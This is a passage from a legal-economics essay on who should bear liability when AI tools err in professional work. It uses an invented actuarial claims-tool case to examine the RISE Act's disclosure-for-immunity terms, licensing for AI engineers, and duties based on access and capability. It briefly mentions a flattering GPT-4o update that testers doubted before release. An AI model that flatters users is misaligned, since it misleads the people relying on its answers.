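The model is limited because it leaves out harm to people and assumes that the specialist always complies and that each company knows exactly how much safety the other has added. Its result also depends on the developer knowing about the rule and responding to it. A developer with millions of customers is unlikely to test less because actuaries have a standard on modelling. A vendor that sells to actuaries could well do so, since its customers have to validate the flags anyway. The rules for American actuaries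 bind only the last party in the chain, so making them stricter while leaving vendors alone carries some risk that vendors will test less.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, introduced the *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in June 2025. Under the bill, a developer that publishes certain documents would be immune from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client.

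To count as a learned professional, a person needs specialised training, a licence or other authorisation from a federal or state authority, a duty of care to clients, and independent judgement in using tools. Doctors and lawyers clearly qualify. American actuaries get their credentials from private societies, although those who certify pension plans also need federal enrolment. So a vendor sued over an error in a reserve would have to argue that state insurance rules "authorise" the actuary who signed it.

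Under the bill, developers include any company that sells an AI product under its own name, even if another company made the underlying model. The vendor of the claims tool would therefore have to publish its own documents to get immunity.

| Document | Required contents | What the actuary might learn from the vendor's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model card | Training data sources, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards | That the vendor designed the tool for claims managers |
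| Model specification | Hidden instructions, guiding documents used in training, and guidance for the people who rate the model's answers | That the instructions tell the model to flag a claim when in doubt |
| Documentation for professionals | Known limitations, ways the product fails, and suitable uses | Possibly that the tool isn't meant for reserves |

The specification would be the most useful document for the actuary, who otherwise must rely on the vendor being willing to describe its instructions. The vendor could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety, but it would have to justify each omission in writing. The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers", which is an undemanding standard because most developers disclose so little.

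Under the bill, a developer has 30 days to update its documents after it releases a new version or discovers a significant new way the product fails. A developer that misses the deadline loses immunity only if the missing update causes harm after that date. VentureBeat (2025) wrongly reported that missing the deadline is enough to lose immunity. In the invented case, an actuary who ran the files ten days after the vendor's update could not sue the vendor for carelessness, even if the vendor had announced nothing.

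The bill's immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or uses outside professional work, and people could still sue under state law for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. The bill makes no exception for ordinary carelessness, so it would protect developers from the claims that a standard of care exists to allow.

The bill was meant to take effect on 1 December 2025. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as "Introduced", the earliest stage, on 3 August 2026.

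### Does publishing count as care?

Suppose the documents in the $1 million example cost the developer $2,000 to prepare and that publishing them makes it immune. It has no financial reason to spend $20,000 on testing as well. The professional bears the loss and checks the output, and the total is:

$2,000 + $15,000 + $50,000 = $67,000

That is $2,000 worse than leaving every loss with the professional and requiring no documents, and $7,000 worse than a rule under which both take care.

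This assumes that reading the documents doesn't improve anyone's checking, which is probably too pessimistic. An actuary who knows that the model flags borderline claims will look for false alarms first. If such knowledge lowered the chance of a loss after the professional's check from 5% to 4.3%, the total would fall to $60,000, the same as if the developer had done the testing. The gain could be larger if a professional read the documents and decided not to use the tool for that job.

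The developer has to describe "known" limitations, but one that does little testing knows of few. Publishing the specification would reveal a bad instruction, but not that the model misreads an abbreviation nobody has tested. So publication can replace care where the risk comes from a choice the developer made and can write down, but not where somebody has to look for the fault.

Congress could fix this by making immunity depend on testing. A vendor that sells a product to actuaries would have to test it on settled claims and publish the error rates. Publication would then be evidence of care, and the rule would resemble the one in the example, under which a developer pays unless it met a standard.

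The immunity might also interfere with contracts. It overrides "any claim arising under State law" over such an error. Read literally, that includes a claim that the vendor broke a promise of accuracy. A court might read the phrase more narrowly. If it didn't, a careful vendor that wanted to guarantee its product's accuracy could not make the guarantee binding.

### The case for the bill and against it

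The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), argued that developers face legal risk even when trained professionals use their tools responsibly, and that differing state rules discourage investment. It stressed that the bill does not grant blanket immunity and that licensed professionals "are ultimately responsible for the advice and decisions they make." The concern about uncertainty has some merit because, as Shavell explains, people who can't tell where a court will set the standard may spend too much on precautions.

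The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that advised the senator's office on the draft, tentatively endorsed the bill, according to VentureBeat. It had three reservations. A company could turn down the deal, accept liability and keep its specifications secret. Thirty days could be too long to wait in a crisis. And companies might black out too much, so the group suggested requiring them to explain how each omission serves the public interest.

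Vendors of reserving tools would probably turn down the immunity deal, because an insurer that lost only money could rarely sue them anyway. Immunity is worth much more to makers of medical software, because an injured patient might otherwise have a claim against them. Companies would therefore be most likely to accept the deal where their products can hurt people, and patients would give up the most by losing those claims.

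Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, call safe harbours that limit existing liability "a risky bet" under uncertainty. They were commenting on a California policy report, not this bill, but the argument applies here too. Lawmakers can write a good safe harbour only if they know in advance which precautions work. A court applying strict liability only has to establish what harm occurred and who caused it, leaving the developer to work out how to prevent it. Nobody yet knows which precautions matter most for language models, so the critics' argument seems stronger to me for now.

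Other bills would increase developers' liability. Steptoe lists the AI LEAD Act, by the Democrat Richard Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, which would make developers and deployers liable for harm their systems cause to businesses or consumers. It might give the insurer in the invented case the claim against the vendor that it now lacks, but it hadn't moved past introduction either. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

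Reuters reported in September that Senate negotiators were discussing a duty for AI companies to design safe products (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. A duty aimed at major risks would probably do little about misread claim notes, and overriding state laws could remove protections that professionals and their clients have now.

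### Licensing the engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Sharma (2025) proposes extending professional licensing to developers, so that engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products. They would have to complete standardised training, demonstrate competence, and follow technical and ethical standards for each field. The profession would police itself, and engineers whose work fell below a minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

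Sharma's main example is the rush to build medical AI early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in under four weeks. Reviewers later found basic errors in how the developers had trained and tested them, and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some. She doubts that regulators have the expertise to prevent such errors or that lawsuits do much to stop them.

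Her proposal would fill a gap, because nobody who supplies the claims tool has signed an opinion on it or holds a professional licence that could be revoked. A licensed engineer at the vendor could sign a statement that the tool had passed specified tests on claim notes, and the actuary could rely on that statement much as an auditor relies on a specialist's work.

It would also give engineers grounds to refuse. If their licences had been at stake, the OpenAI testers who had doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update might have objected more strongly, though the company might still have released it.

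The proposal fits foundation models less well than medical tools. Hundreds of people work on a large model, and it is unclear which of them would sign. An engineer must have responsible charge of a drawing before sealing it, and probably no one had that kind of charge over the whole model. Field-specific standards are also hard to apply to a product that isn't made for a particular field. Both problems are smaller at the vendor, which has a smaller team and one use in mind.

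Licences don't guarantee care either. The lawyers who filed invented citations were licensed, and so was the engineer who sealed AI-drafted plans after a cursory look. Licensing also tends to raise costs and keep people out, and it would not cover developers in other countries unless buyers insisted on it. Licensing seems most useful for products sold for medicine, engineering or financial reporting, where buyers already expect someone to sign.

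### Duty according to access and capability

Duties could instead depend on what each party can find out and change, whatever its place in the chain. Barrett and colleagues' voluntary guidance takes this approach. It assigns each risk task both to whoever in the chain is best placed to do it and to any organisation that has, or could develop, enough information or ability to do something useful about the risk.

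Without the second condition, duties would go only to whoever knew most, so each task would have one owner and everyone else could stop. In the $1 million example, the developer and the professional can both do something useful, so both should act, which is also the cheapest outcome. Because the condition includes ability that an organisation *could* develop, a vendor can't escape the duty by never testing its product on claim notes.

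For the claims tool, the developer and the vendor would each test their own part and announce changes to it. The firm would give staff time to read files, and the actuary would decide which files to read and whether the result was good enough to sign. Legislators could base liability on this division by making each company pay for losses it would have prevented by doing its own task, and leaving the professional liable for the rest.

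It would still be hard to prove that a company neglected its task, since the evidence is usually in the company's own files. Lawmakers could require the developer or vendor to show that it did the work, and make it pay if it can't. A developer could then no longer avoid liability by keeping poor records or refusing to open them. The paperwork would burden small vendors, so the required proof should be short, perhaps a dated test on a fixed set of files.

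Leaving the remaining loss with the professional also makes them consider whether to use the model at all. Suppose the model in the example would save the firm only $30,000 of staff time. A professional who has to pay for the check and bear the remaining loss expects costs of $40,000 and would do the work by hand. If the developer bore the remaining loss, the professional would pay only $15,000 for the check and would use the model, even though the precautions and expected losses total $60,000. The developer could prevent this by charging more for risky uses, but it would have to know what each customer was using the model for.
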